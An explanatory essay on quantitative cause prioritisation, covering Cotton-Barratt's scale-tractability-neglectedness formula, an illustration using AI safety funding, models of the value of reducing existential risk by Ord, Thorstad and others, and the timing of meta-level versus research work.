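In *kB*/*z*, *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*z* is its neglectedness and *k* is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt took the match as some evidence that the checklist was sound. It is fairly weak evidence, because almost any formula with diminishing returns will contain the size of the prize, a term for past spending and something left over. The bigger gain was a definition for the leftover part:

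*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. Doubling total spending adds *k* × ln 2 to the chance of success. If a thousandfold increase in spending has a 50% chance of producing a solution, each doubling adds 5 percentage points.

Because of the logarithm, even a large error in *y* has a limited effect. Raising *y* from ten times present spending to a million times raises ln(*y*/*z*) only from 2.3 to 13.8, a factor of six. Cotton-Barratt thought this fortunate, since the amount of work still to do is harder to guess than either of the other factors.

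Tractability can still fall close to zero in two ways. A perpetual-motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so *p* is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but only with budgets far larger than today's, so the box of plausible difficulties starts far above *z*. Cotton-Barratt added a correction factor, θ (theta), for cases like the second, where the box doesn't correctly model the effect of the next dollar.

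### Adding other funders

Funders usually work on problems that others also fund. If the others spend *R* dollars a year, an extra dollar pays for 1/*R* of a year's work and brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years, which is worth *B*/*R*. If they spend $100 million a year, for example, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by between three and four days.

But *R* will have changed by the time the solution arrives. Suppose spending grows at a steady rate *f*. Today's dollar then buys less time, because it replaces a smaller part of a later and larger budget. Growth also takes the field through the range of possible difficulties faster, which raises the chance of success in any one year to about *pf*/ln(*y*/*z*). Adding up *B*/*R* over all future years, with *R* growing, gives about *B*/(*fR*). When these are multiplied, the growth rate cancels:

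expected benefit per dollar = *pB* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

A result above 1 means the benefit exceeds the cost. Neglectedness is now 1 divided by annual spending, rather than 1 divided by total spending as in the sole funder's formula.

The formula assumes that other funders don't react to the extra dollar, that the solution comes all at once, and that *B* has the same present value whenever the solution comes. The last assumption is plausible for a discovery that multiplies economic output, if output grows at about the discount rate. Cotton-Barratt also left out the small benefit that, once somebody solves the problem, the extra early research dollar has freed a later dollar for another use. He thought this omission would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

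His example was nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. Since ln 100 is 4.6, the benefit is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 for every dollar spent. He concluded that society may be significantly underinvesting in fusion, and that a more careful calculation with better numbers might be worthwhile.

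Much of that $22 is a long way off. If fusion spending grew by 5% a year, total spending would take about 94 years to grow a hundredfold. If each year of delay also reduced the benefit's present value by 2%, the $22 would fall to about $15.

### An illustration with AI safety

The example below applies the same formula to current figures for AI safety. It only illustrates how the formula behaves, because two of the four inputs are little more than placeholders.

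Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grantmaking, lists the main funders' giving. The amounts add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one source. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

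To estimate *B*, Jones (2025) assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding one year's share is worth $5,000 per person. For 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that comes to $1,700 billion a year. This figure excludes the rest of the world and all later generations. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%, which gives a figure of the same order for the United States.

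For tractability, the example uses Cotton-Barratt's guess for fusion, a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has increased a hundredfold. The result is 0.5 × 1,700 / (1.85 × 4.6), or about $100 of benefit per dollar.

| Change to the inputs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| Annual spending of $0.57 billion, as in 2025 | $320 |
| A further $5 billion a year of safety work inside AI companies | $27 |
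| Even odds within a 10,000-fold increase in total spending | $50 |
| A 5% chance of a solution within the hundredfold increase | $10 |
| A risk of 10% over two decades | $1,000 |
| A risk of 0.1% over two decades | $10 |
| $5 billion more in companies, 10,000-fold increase, 5% chance, 0.1% risk | $0.13 |

The table includes a row for AI companies because grant totals leave out the companies' own spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. If the leading companies together spent $100 billion a year on computing, a 5% share would be $5 billion, nearly three times the listed grants. Both numbers are assumptions, but they show how much an estimate of neglectedness depends on whose spending is included.

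A hundredfold error about how much work remains only halves the result, as Cotton-Barratt expected. Errors in the size of the risk or the chance of a solution change the result proportionally, and several pessimistic guesses together turn a hundredfold return into a loss. Someone who already thinks AI risk is tiny or alignment is hopeless will find no reason in the formula to change their mind.

The formula's result also depends on how much other donors spend in the future. Listed spending more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, but the growth rate cancels out only if spending keeps growing steadily until the problem is solved. If donors instead held spending at $1.85 billion a year, the formula would give about $460 per dollar, because today's dollar would still be worth 1/*R* of a year's work whenever the solution came. That figure includes solutions that arrive generations from now.

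For AI, such late solutions may be worthless. Suppose dangerous systems arrive when the field has spent $20 billion in total, and a solution helps only if it comes first. An extra dollar then has about a 1-in-184-billion chance of making a solution arrive in time. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $34 trillion to the same 340 million people, so the expected benefit is about $185 per dollar. If the field had spent $100 billion by then, it would be $37. These figures are close to the original $100 partly by luck, but they suggest that the deadline changes what the calculation means more than the rough size of its result.

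### The version in which the units cancel

In a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt gave a more general form of the three factors. He began with the value of a little extra work and split it into three ratios:

value of extra work = (value gained / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in work) × (proportional increase in work / extra work)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true whatever the shape of returns. Cotton-Barratt called the split mathematically trivial but argued that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Tractability is the middle ratio, which economists call an elasticity. The last ratio is 1 divided by the total work being done. He preferred to call it "uncrowdedness", because some people used "neglected" to mean that a cause deserved more money.

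He also separated two meanings of "priority". Climate change may deserve a very large share of the world's total spending and still be a poor place for the next dollar, because so much is already spent on it. A government planning for a whole society often needs to know what share of total spending each cause should get, while a small foundation needs to know where to put the next dollar.

80,000 Hours, working with FHI staff, turned this into a scoring system. Its tractability score, which it calls solvability, depends on how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources going to it. Two points on any factor represent a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying.

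For example, suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points (which scores 16 points), that 10,000 people work on it (4 points), and that doubling that number would solve 1% of it (4 points). The total is 24 points. Multiplying gives the same answer. One more person increases the workforce by 0.01%, which solves about a millionth of the problem and so cuts the risk by about 1 in 10 million.

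80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only if their scores differ by at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the real gaps are that large.

The three factors also describe only the cause, whereas Cotton-Barratt treated the value of a project as roughly the product of its cause, its method and its team. He showed estimates for global health alone in which the best methods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. A funder that spends all its time ranking causes could easily lose more by choosing a poor grant than it gained from the ranking.

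*Should you still use the ITN framework?* (2022) argues that most analyses discuss importance, tractability and neglectedness but never multiply them together. Its example is an 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk that measured tractability per unit of effort, including skilled people, but measured neglectedness in dollars. The units don't cancel, and the dollar figure may not matter much if the field is short of talent.

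The post recommends estimating the good done per dollar directly, using whatever steps suit the problem. For violence against women, it starts from studies that found a cost of about $100 per year of healthy life saved. If the true cost is ten times higher, it is still $1,000 per year, about as good as GiveWell's top recommendations. This method works only where somebody has studied a particular way of helping, which is seldom true of existential risk. One reader defended keeping the factors separate, because a tenfold change in one guessed probability can change their product from excellent to worthless. That worry is fair, but a funder with one budget has to combine the factors somehow, and leaving the calculation unstated doesn't make the guess more accurate.

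### How much tractability varies between causes

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, argues that the claim that one cause is 100 times as tractable as another is much stronger than it sounds. Someone might make this claim to defend a cause when the alternative is 300 times as large.

Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and starts from a baseline problem that each doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard. With a thousand times the resources, for example, humanity would surely have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare among those that are large and neglected. So most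 problems that people seriously consider should fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

This extends Cotton-Barratt's remark about the logarithm in *k*, and it has the same exceptions. A problem may be impossible, or there may be no known way to approach it, as with teleportation, where a researcher wouldn't know what to try first. Returns may also not be logarithmic. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne throughout, so knowing how much has already been spent does little to predict what the next dollar will achieve.

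AI safety may lack a plan. A commenter below Kwa's post said that the research institute MIRI saw no promising way to approach the core of the alignment problem. Another reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who has long worked on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, found almost all the AI governance projects he looked into as likely to do harm as good. If that's right, a doubling could be expected to solve almost none of the problem, or to make it worse, even if the problem isn't hard in the usual sense.

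Other readers criticised the width of the range. One listed mathematical tasks that take from 10 hours to more than 100,000, a spread of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though it shrinks to two without the easiest and hardest tasks. Kwa and a critic also discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without progress. Kwa would still put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours above 1% unless there was strong evidence that it was out of reach. The critic thought the chance might well be below 1% for a student who had run out of tools. Much of the disagreement is about whether the student can learn new tools. A research field usually can, which favours Kwa's view, but it may take much longer than one would expect from doubling this year's budget.

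Kwa's range is probably a good default for well-defined problems that people know how to start on. Even within that range, a tenfold error in tractability would turn the $100 in the AI example into $10 or $1,000.

### When neglect is a bad sign

Neglectedness is attractive because it is often the easiest factor to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread. One danger is counting it twice. A young field has many easy opportunities, so someone using the informal checklist may call it both neglected and tractable for the same reason. The quantified version avoids this if the user sticks to its definition of tractability, which is the share of the problem solved by a *proportional* increase in resources. The easy opportunities in a small field are then reflected in how little it costs to double those resources.

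A cause may also be neglected because other people considered it and had good reason to reject it. Suppose two causes have equal scale, but one gets a thousandth of the other's funding. If the next dollar does equal good in both, the neglected cause must be a thousand times less tractable, which is far outside Kwa's range. So anyone who accepts Kwa's argument must believe the world often misallocates money by large factors.

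Whether that is believable depends on who would benefit. Governments and investors have strong reasons to fund cheap energy, so a route to it that they have neglected is suspect. They have much weaker reasons to protect people who will live in 500 years, so a funder who cares about those people can expect to find good opportunities that others have neglected. This is the best argument for applying neglectedness to existential risk, but it is weaker for the part of AI risk that threatens people alive today.

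Very neglected causes may have little or nothing to fund. One commenter on Kwa's post had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for giving and found no organisations working on it. The law might also prevent foreign money from funding a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China. In cases like these, as with the Covid-19 vaccine, the first dollars may achieve very little, and a formula that includes 1/*R* gives its highest score where it is least reliable.

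The assumption that other funders won't react is doubtful too. Cotton-Barratt thought it would hold in the very short term. Over time, new money might attract more by showing that a field is worthwhile, or drive some away by using up the best opportunities. For example, according to Manifund, when the new grantmaking scheme Lightcone Commons was announced in July 2026, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn's tentative $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other funders. A donor whose gift completed that sum would have attracted far more than they gave.

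Displacement has the opposite effect. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a group, and a larger funder responds by cutting its own grant by $800,000 and spending that money on work half as valuable. The foundation has in effect done $600,000 worth of good. A funder that ignored the value of the work the displaced money went on to support would put the figure at only $200,000.

Neglectedness also depends on future funding, because a problem that looks neglected today may attract a great deal of money before it becomes urgent. Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new donors in AI safety, which lowers the value of spending that could wait. But it also argues that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

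### Where a cause begins and ends

All three factors depend on how the user defines the problem, but in principle their product should not. Fewer than 10% of people in the world are undernourished, so one could define the problem as feeding everyone, which is more than 90% solved, or as ending the hunger that remains. The second definition makes the scale a tenth as large, but each million people fed is then ten times as big a share of the problem.

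The boundary starts to matter when people estimate tractability from a rule of thumb. *ITN 201* (2025), a post on the framework's pitfalls that Cotton-Barratt, Dalton and Ord commented on in draft, shows how to exploit this. In its example, a plan to vaccinate 100 people is redefined as a cause that includes another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. This increases the scale about a thousandfold but leaves neglectedness unchanged, since nobody is spending anything on the extra people. If Kwa's range limits the loss of tractability to a factor of 100, the cause now looks ten times better, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

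Few people would do this on purpose, but it can easily happen by accident with broad causes. For example, "preparing for an intelligence explosion" (a very rapid rise in AI capability) might include deciding how humanity should use the resources of other galaxies. Including that decision enormously increases the cause's scale but may not increase what a grant can achieve this year.

A related mistake is to measure a problem's scale broadly but the spending on it narrowly. Someone might estimate the value of better decision-making across all major institutions, then count only the few people who describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making", even though civil servants, auditors and management consultants have long worked on parts of that problem. The AI safety example has the same fault, because its *B* covers the whole risk from AI while its $1.85 billion covers only philanthropy.

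*ITN 201* recommends defining the problem by the work the money would pay for, then reducing the scale to match. Its author doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If unlimited research could remove only half of the risk in the example, *B* would halve, and the benefit would drop from $100 to $50 per dollar. According to the post, the three factors are most reliable for comparing narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes. AI safety and pandemic prevention are much broader and less alike, so a twofold or threefold difference between their scores shouldn't shift much funding between them.

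## Putting a value on a reduction in existential risk

The AI safety example counted only what Americans alive today would pay to avoid a risk of death. A funder who also cares about later generations needs a figure for scale that includes the future a reduction in risk would save. Several writers had argued that this future is so large that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) showed that a simple and natural model makes the value of reducing the risk large, but not overwhelming. He then asked what would have to be true for the value to become vast.

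Ord did not publish the full memo, but a shorter version became an appendix to his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Sittler (2018) rebuilt the model step by step in *The expected value of the long-term future* and quoted from the original.

### The same risk in every century

To argue for reducing existential risk, people often multiply *A*, the value of humanity reaching its full potential, by 1 − *R*, the chance of reaching it. If *A* is immense, even a tiny fall in *R* seems to outweigh everything else. But *R* is the total risk of failure over all time, which is very hard to estimate and easy to confuse with this century's risk. The formula also assigns no value to a civilisation that flourishes for a thousand centuries and then dies out.

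Ord's model goes century by century and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Suppose humanity faces the same risk, *r*, in each century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving *t* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives:

expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

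Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. So:

gain = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of a given percentage cut in risk doesn't depend on the level of risk, which cancels out. A 10% cut takes a 20% risk down to 18%, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1%, the same cut adds only 0.01 points, but to the chance of a future worth 1,000 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Eliminating this century's risk altogether gains one century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save, and Ord saw "no sweet spot" between high and low risk.

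With 8 billion people alive at a time, even one century contains about 10 billion lifetimes of 80 years. A project that removed a millionth of this century's risk would gain about 10,000 lifetimes. At GiveWell's 2022 estimate of around $5,000 per life, bed nets would save that many lives for $50 million. Someone who gives future people equal weight should prefer the risk project if it costs less than that, and bed nets if it costs more. On this model, reducing existential risk could well be a better use of money than other causes, but that depends on what it costs.

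The result depends on measuring the reduction as a fraction of the existing risk. If a project instead removes a fixed 0.1 percentage points, it gains 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2%. Ord thought fractions more realistic, because removing a percentage point should be much harder when few are left. He also thought the modest gain fit the difficulty of the task. Halving this century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or living with far more surveillance.

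### When the danger is temporary

The answer changes completely if the risk falls later. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Survival is now worth 1,000 centuries, and the cut still raises the chance of survival by 0.2*f*:

gain = 0.2*f* × 1,000*v* = 200*fv*

A 10% cut gains 20 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. If *s* is the later risk, the gain is *fv* × *r*/*s*, so in this case a higher risk this century makes the work more valuable. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous but temporary phase the time of perils.

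The same 10% cut made next century, when the risk has dropped to 0.1%, gains only a tenth of a century. A funder that believes in a time of perils should therefore make sure its work takes effect before the danger ends. It doesn't always need to hurry, because if the danger lasts for five centuries, a 10% cut in any one of them raises the chance of reaching safety by the same amount.

A long period of danger lowers the value of each cut in risk, because humanity is less likely to reach the safe centuries at the end. Thorstad (2023) calculated the size of this effect in *High risk, low reward*. The table gives the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% per century until the danger ends.

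| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

(In a late draft, Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16.)

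After 20 centuries at 20% risk per century, humanity survives in only about 1% of possible worlds. Reducing risk is worth more when the risk during the dangerous period is lower. In Sittler's example, where the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and then 0.1%, a 10% cut gains about 3.9 centuries, compared with 2.8 in the table.

Ord saw that the value could also become vast if work done now lowered the risk in every later century too. For example, some lessons from nuclear arms control might carry over to future weapons, and stable institutions might deal with new risks as they appear. If the cut applies for ever, the gain is *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. A 10% cut is then worth 111 centuries at a risk of 0.1%, but only 0.56 at 20%. Thorstad doubts that anything founded today will still be lowering risk in millions of years. A cut that lasts for ten centuries can gain at most ten centuries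 of value, even if it removes all the risk in them.

### Thorstad's challenge and the replies

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that a high estimate of existential risk this century usually counts against the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable. Many people who work on existential risk believe both, and tend to treat the first as support for the second. If risk is constant, a higher estimate of *r* does not change the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction, and it lowers the value of cutting it by a fixed amount.

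The conflict gets worse if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one and the hundredth 10,000 times as much. A 10% cut in risk then gains 49,950 times the value of this century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%. The gains differ this much because most of the value lies in distant centuries, which pessimists don't expect humanity to reach.

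Thorstad concludes that pessimists need a time of perils that is short and leads to very low risk, and he finds the usual arguments for such a period weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which people who grow richer care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of danger, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a device for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 6 from all causes.

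In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by managing other risks. This is a serious gap, because many pessimists see AI as both the main threat and the most likely solution.

Carl Shulman, who has long written on existential risk, replied below Thorstad's forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that the risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties for billions of years. He also pointed out that this outcome needn't be certain for a cut in risk to have a high value. If there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century, the expected gain from a cut is about 21*fv*, nearly all of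 it from the unlikely case. The value is low only if one is extremely confident that lasting safety is impossible.

Thorstad told another commenter that the risk has to fall fast and keep falling, and that someone should specify a mechanism for this. He also accepted that his paper can be read to mean that pessimists should probably believe in a time of perils. The remaining disagreement is over how much probability to assign to such a period without a detailed explanation for it.

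Another commenter argued that constant risk is implausible because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. If humanity survives ten centuries, the probability that the risk is 20% falls from 50% to about 10%. Expected risk therefore declines over time even though the true risk never changes.

This is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it doesn't make a fractional cut more valuable. The cut gains *fv* in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so its expected gain is *fv*. Multiplying the average risk this century by the average value of survival would give about 56*fv*, a mistake that one participant in the discussion warned against. It combines the risk from worlds that are always dangerous with the long future from worlds that are always safe. The gain is large only if the same world is dangerous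 now and safe later.

How long humanity could last may depend on whether there is a limit to the dangerous technologies it can invent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to be nearly sure either way about humanity surviving for a billion years. Sittler had already examined this claim. If each century brings new technologies with even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.005%. If the list of possible technologies is finite, humanity only has to survive those on the list. Still, if 500 of them each carried a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.7%.

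Another reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, does not assume lasting safety. Advanced technology might create enormous value quickly, for example through vast numbers of happy digital minds, before humanity eventually dies out. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for ever but every century after this one is worth 1,000 times as much. A cut in risk then gains about 800*fv*, four times as much as in the time-of-perils example. So Thorstad's conclusion also depends on any great increase in value being slow or far off.

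### Growth, persistence and shorter periods

A model that uses centuries as its unit is too coarse for a funder who expects advanced AI within decades. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilt the model with years as the unit. The user can choose any path for risk, any path for value and any persistence, which is his term for how long a project keeps working.

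The table below gives his results for a project that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world at its present value. In the logistic case, value grows almost exponentially until it nears a ceiling.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
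| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The first entry repeats Ord's result, because 0.01% of five years is 0.0005 years, or about four hours. The largest entry is roughly 100 million times bigger. With a time of perils, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the gain by about 6 million, whereas adding a second dangerous period lowers the gain by only about a fifth. A funder would probably learn more by asking how good the future could become than by asking whether another dangerous period will follow this one.

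Muñoz Morán proves that all these values are finite if risk settles at some level above zero, but their size depends heavily on that level. His default after the time of perils is 0.01% a year, which puts the chance of surviving another million years at about 1 in 10⁴³ and so rules out the very long futures Shulman has in mind. A level ten times lower would multiply the gain by about ten if value is constant, and by something like ten thousand if value grows with the cube of time. Someone could defend almost any answer by choosing the long-run risk and the growth path, so the table is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for setting a budget.

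### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A funder may also have to choose between preventing extinction and preventing disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The usual argument for putting extinction first is that humanity would recover from any smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested that assumption against standard population models.

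They imagine policymakers who care only about people alive now and spread their spending so that the last dollar on each risk does equal good for those people. A small donor who cares about all generations should then compare risks by one ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

For extinction, the ratio is 100%/100%, or 1. A disaster that kills half the population has a ratio below 1 if the population recovers, exactly 1 if it stays at half forever, and above 1 if the loss grows.

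The population is certain to recover from a disaster only in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size. Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old limit. If social norms decide family size, nothing pushes the population back up. In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, the scarcity of workers raises wages. Parents can then afford more children, but each hour spent raising them costs more in lost pay. With the authors' parameters, the long-run loss is larger than the original one whenever a disaster kills more than about 13% of people. The authors caution that this result shows only that such an effect is possible.

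Their stronger result doesn't depend on such parameters. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages don't change and, in the economic models, people choose to have the same number of children. The population stays at half what it would have been, and the ratio is 1. Preventing such a war would then be as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

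Alexandrie and Eden even construct an example in which bed nets compete with extinction prevention. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population is permanent, $100 spent this way adds about 1,000 times as many future lives as an existing estimate gives for $100 spent on biosecurity. They don't take the figure literally, since it requires today's fertility patterns to continue indefinitely.

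It also weakens the case for AI safety less than it seems to, because the biosecurity estimate was very low. Each billion dollars spent on the bed-net plan adds about 0.0003% to the expected number of future lives. Anyone who thinks a billion dollars of AI safety work could lower the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would still rank AI safety higher.

The ratio depends on policymakers having already balanced their spending across risks, but the case for neglected causes assumes that they often haven't. According to a forum post on the published version of the work, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, real spending also can't target a single level of severity. Money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of both mild outbreaks and extinction, which makes the two kinds of prevention harder to distinguish.

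### What matters when every option reduces existential risk

A funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to take a view on most of these disputes if it wants to count future generations, but it may not need to count them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

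A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic defence can ignore most of them for another reason. When Cotton-Barratt compares one kind of risk work with another, the value of the future cancels out. If both grants lower only this century's extinction risk, their ranking does not depend on later risk or on growth in value.

The path of risk does matter when the effects of grants last for different lengths of time. Suppose one grant would cut the risk by some fraction for 50 years, and another, perhaps to set up a lasting international institution, would cut it by a third as much for 500 years. On Muñoz Morán's figures with constant value, the second grant is about twice as valuable as the first if risk is constant. If there is a time of perils that ends after a century, the second is about 20% less valuable than the first, because most of its effect comes after the danger has passed.

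Alexandrie and Eden's results matter when one of the options would prevent a disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose a grant for AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, while a grant for nuclear diplomacy lowers the chance of a war that would halve the population by 0.004 points. The nuclear grant saves twice as many future lives if the population never recovers, but the AI grant saves far more if the population recovers within a few generations and humanity's future is very long.

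## Deciding which kinds of work to do first

A funder that has settled on AI safety still has to choose between object-level work, which deals directly with the risk (technical research, for example), and meta-level work, which improves or enlarges what people do later (recruiting, training and choosing priorities). *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) argues that most of the meta-level work should come first. The essay has no equations, and Ord thought that quantitative models might improve on it.

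### Five effects of timing

Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to reduce it, so early work on it is less well aimed.

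Other effects favour an early start. One is course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay adds more specialists it doesn't need. Self-improvement is also more useful the sooner it happens, since people have longer to use what they gain. Ord counts degrees, better management, political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

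Growth means using labour to get more labour later. Money in the bank grows by a few percent a year, but a young movement can grow much faster until it has reached the people most likely to join. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

The last effect is serial depth. Some research may have to go through many stages in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

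Nearsightedness least affects the work of gathering money, influence and committed supporters, because people can use these for whatever turns out to matter. So Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He wanted more meta-level work over the following ten years and more research on specific risks after that.

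This advice assumed that there was plenty of time. In an FHI survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. At that distance, he found it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He didn't derive either number from data. If he meant both comparisons to be with later research, recruiting in 2014 would have been a hundred times as valuable as research that year.

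He allowed for some early research that might show whether a risk was real, earn the subject academic respect, or help a movement raise money and attract members. He said such research is valuable early because of its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. This exception could be broad, since most good research in a new field teaches people something and attracts some of them to the field. In a postscript, he added that early research is also a hedge in case the danger comes sooner than expected.

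### One researcher-year, used in different ways

A small example shows how much the advice depends on the time available. Suppose a funder can pay one researcher's salary for a year. The unit is a well-aimed researcher-year, meaning a year of research done just before the danger arrives, when people can see what they need. Research done 30 years ahead is worth a tenth of that, in line with Ord's guess, and the loss shrinks smoothly as the danger approaches. For research done *t* years ahead:

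value of a researcher-year = 10^(−*t*/30)

Value then halves with every nine years of distance, and research done five years ahead keeps 68% of it.

Instead of paying for research, the funder could invest the money at 3% above wage growth and hire someone at the end. It could also pay a recruiter, who might persuade four students to start research in five years or two experienced engineers to start in one year. The recruits would stay until the danger arrives, paid by other funders.

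| Use of the money | Danger in 5 years | Danger in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research now | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Invest, then hire at the end | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Recruit two engineers | 6.9 | 23 |
| Recruit four students | 0 | 44 |
| Recruit four students who would otherwise have joined two years later | 0 | 1.3 |

If the danger is 30 years away, the four students do 4 × 25 = 100 researcher-years of work, which matches Ord's guess of a hundred hours of work in return for one. Much of that work comes too early to be well aimed, so it is worth only 44 researcher-years. If the danger is five years away, they finish their training just as it arrives, leaving no time for research.

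In the last row, the students would have joined two years later without any help, so the recruiter adds only eight researcher-years, which are the earliest and least well directed. Investing the money would then do more good. Recruits also need salaries. If the same funder has to pay them, recruiting only gives it the option to hire four more people, which is valuable only if good researchers are scarcer than money.

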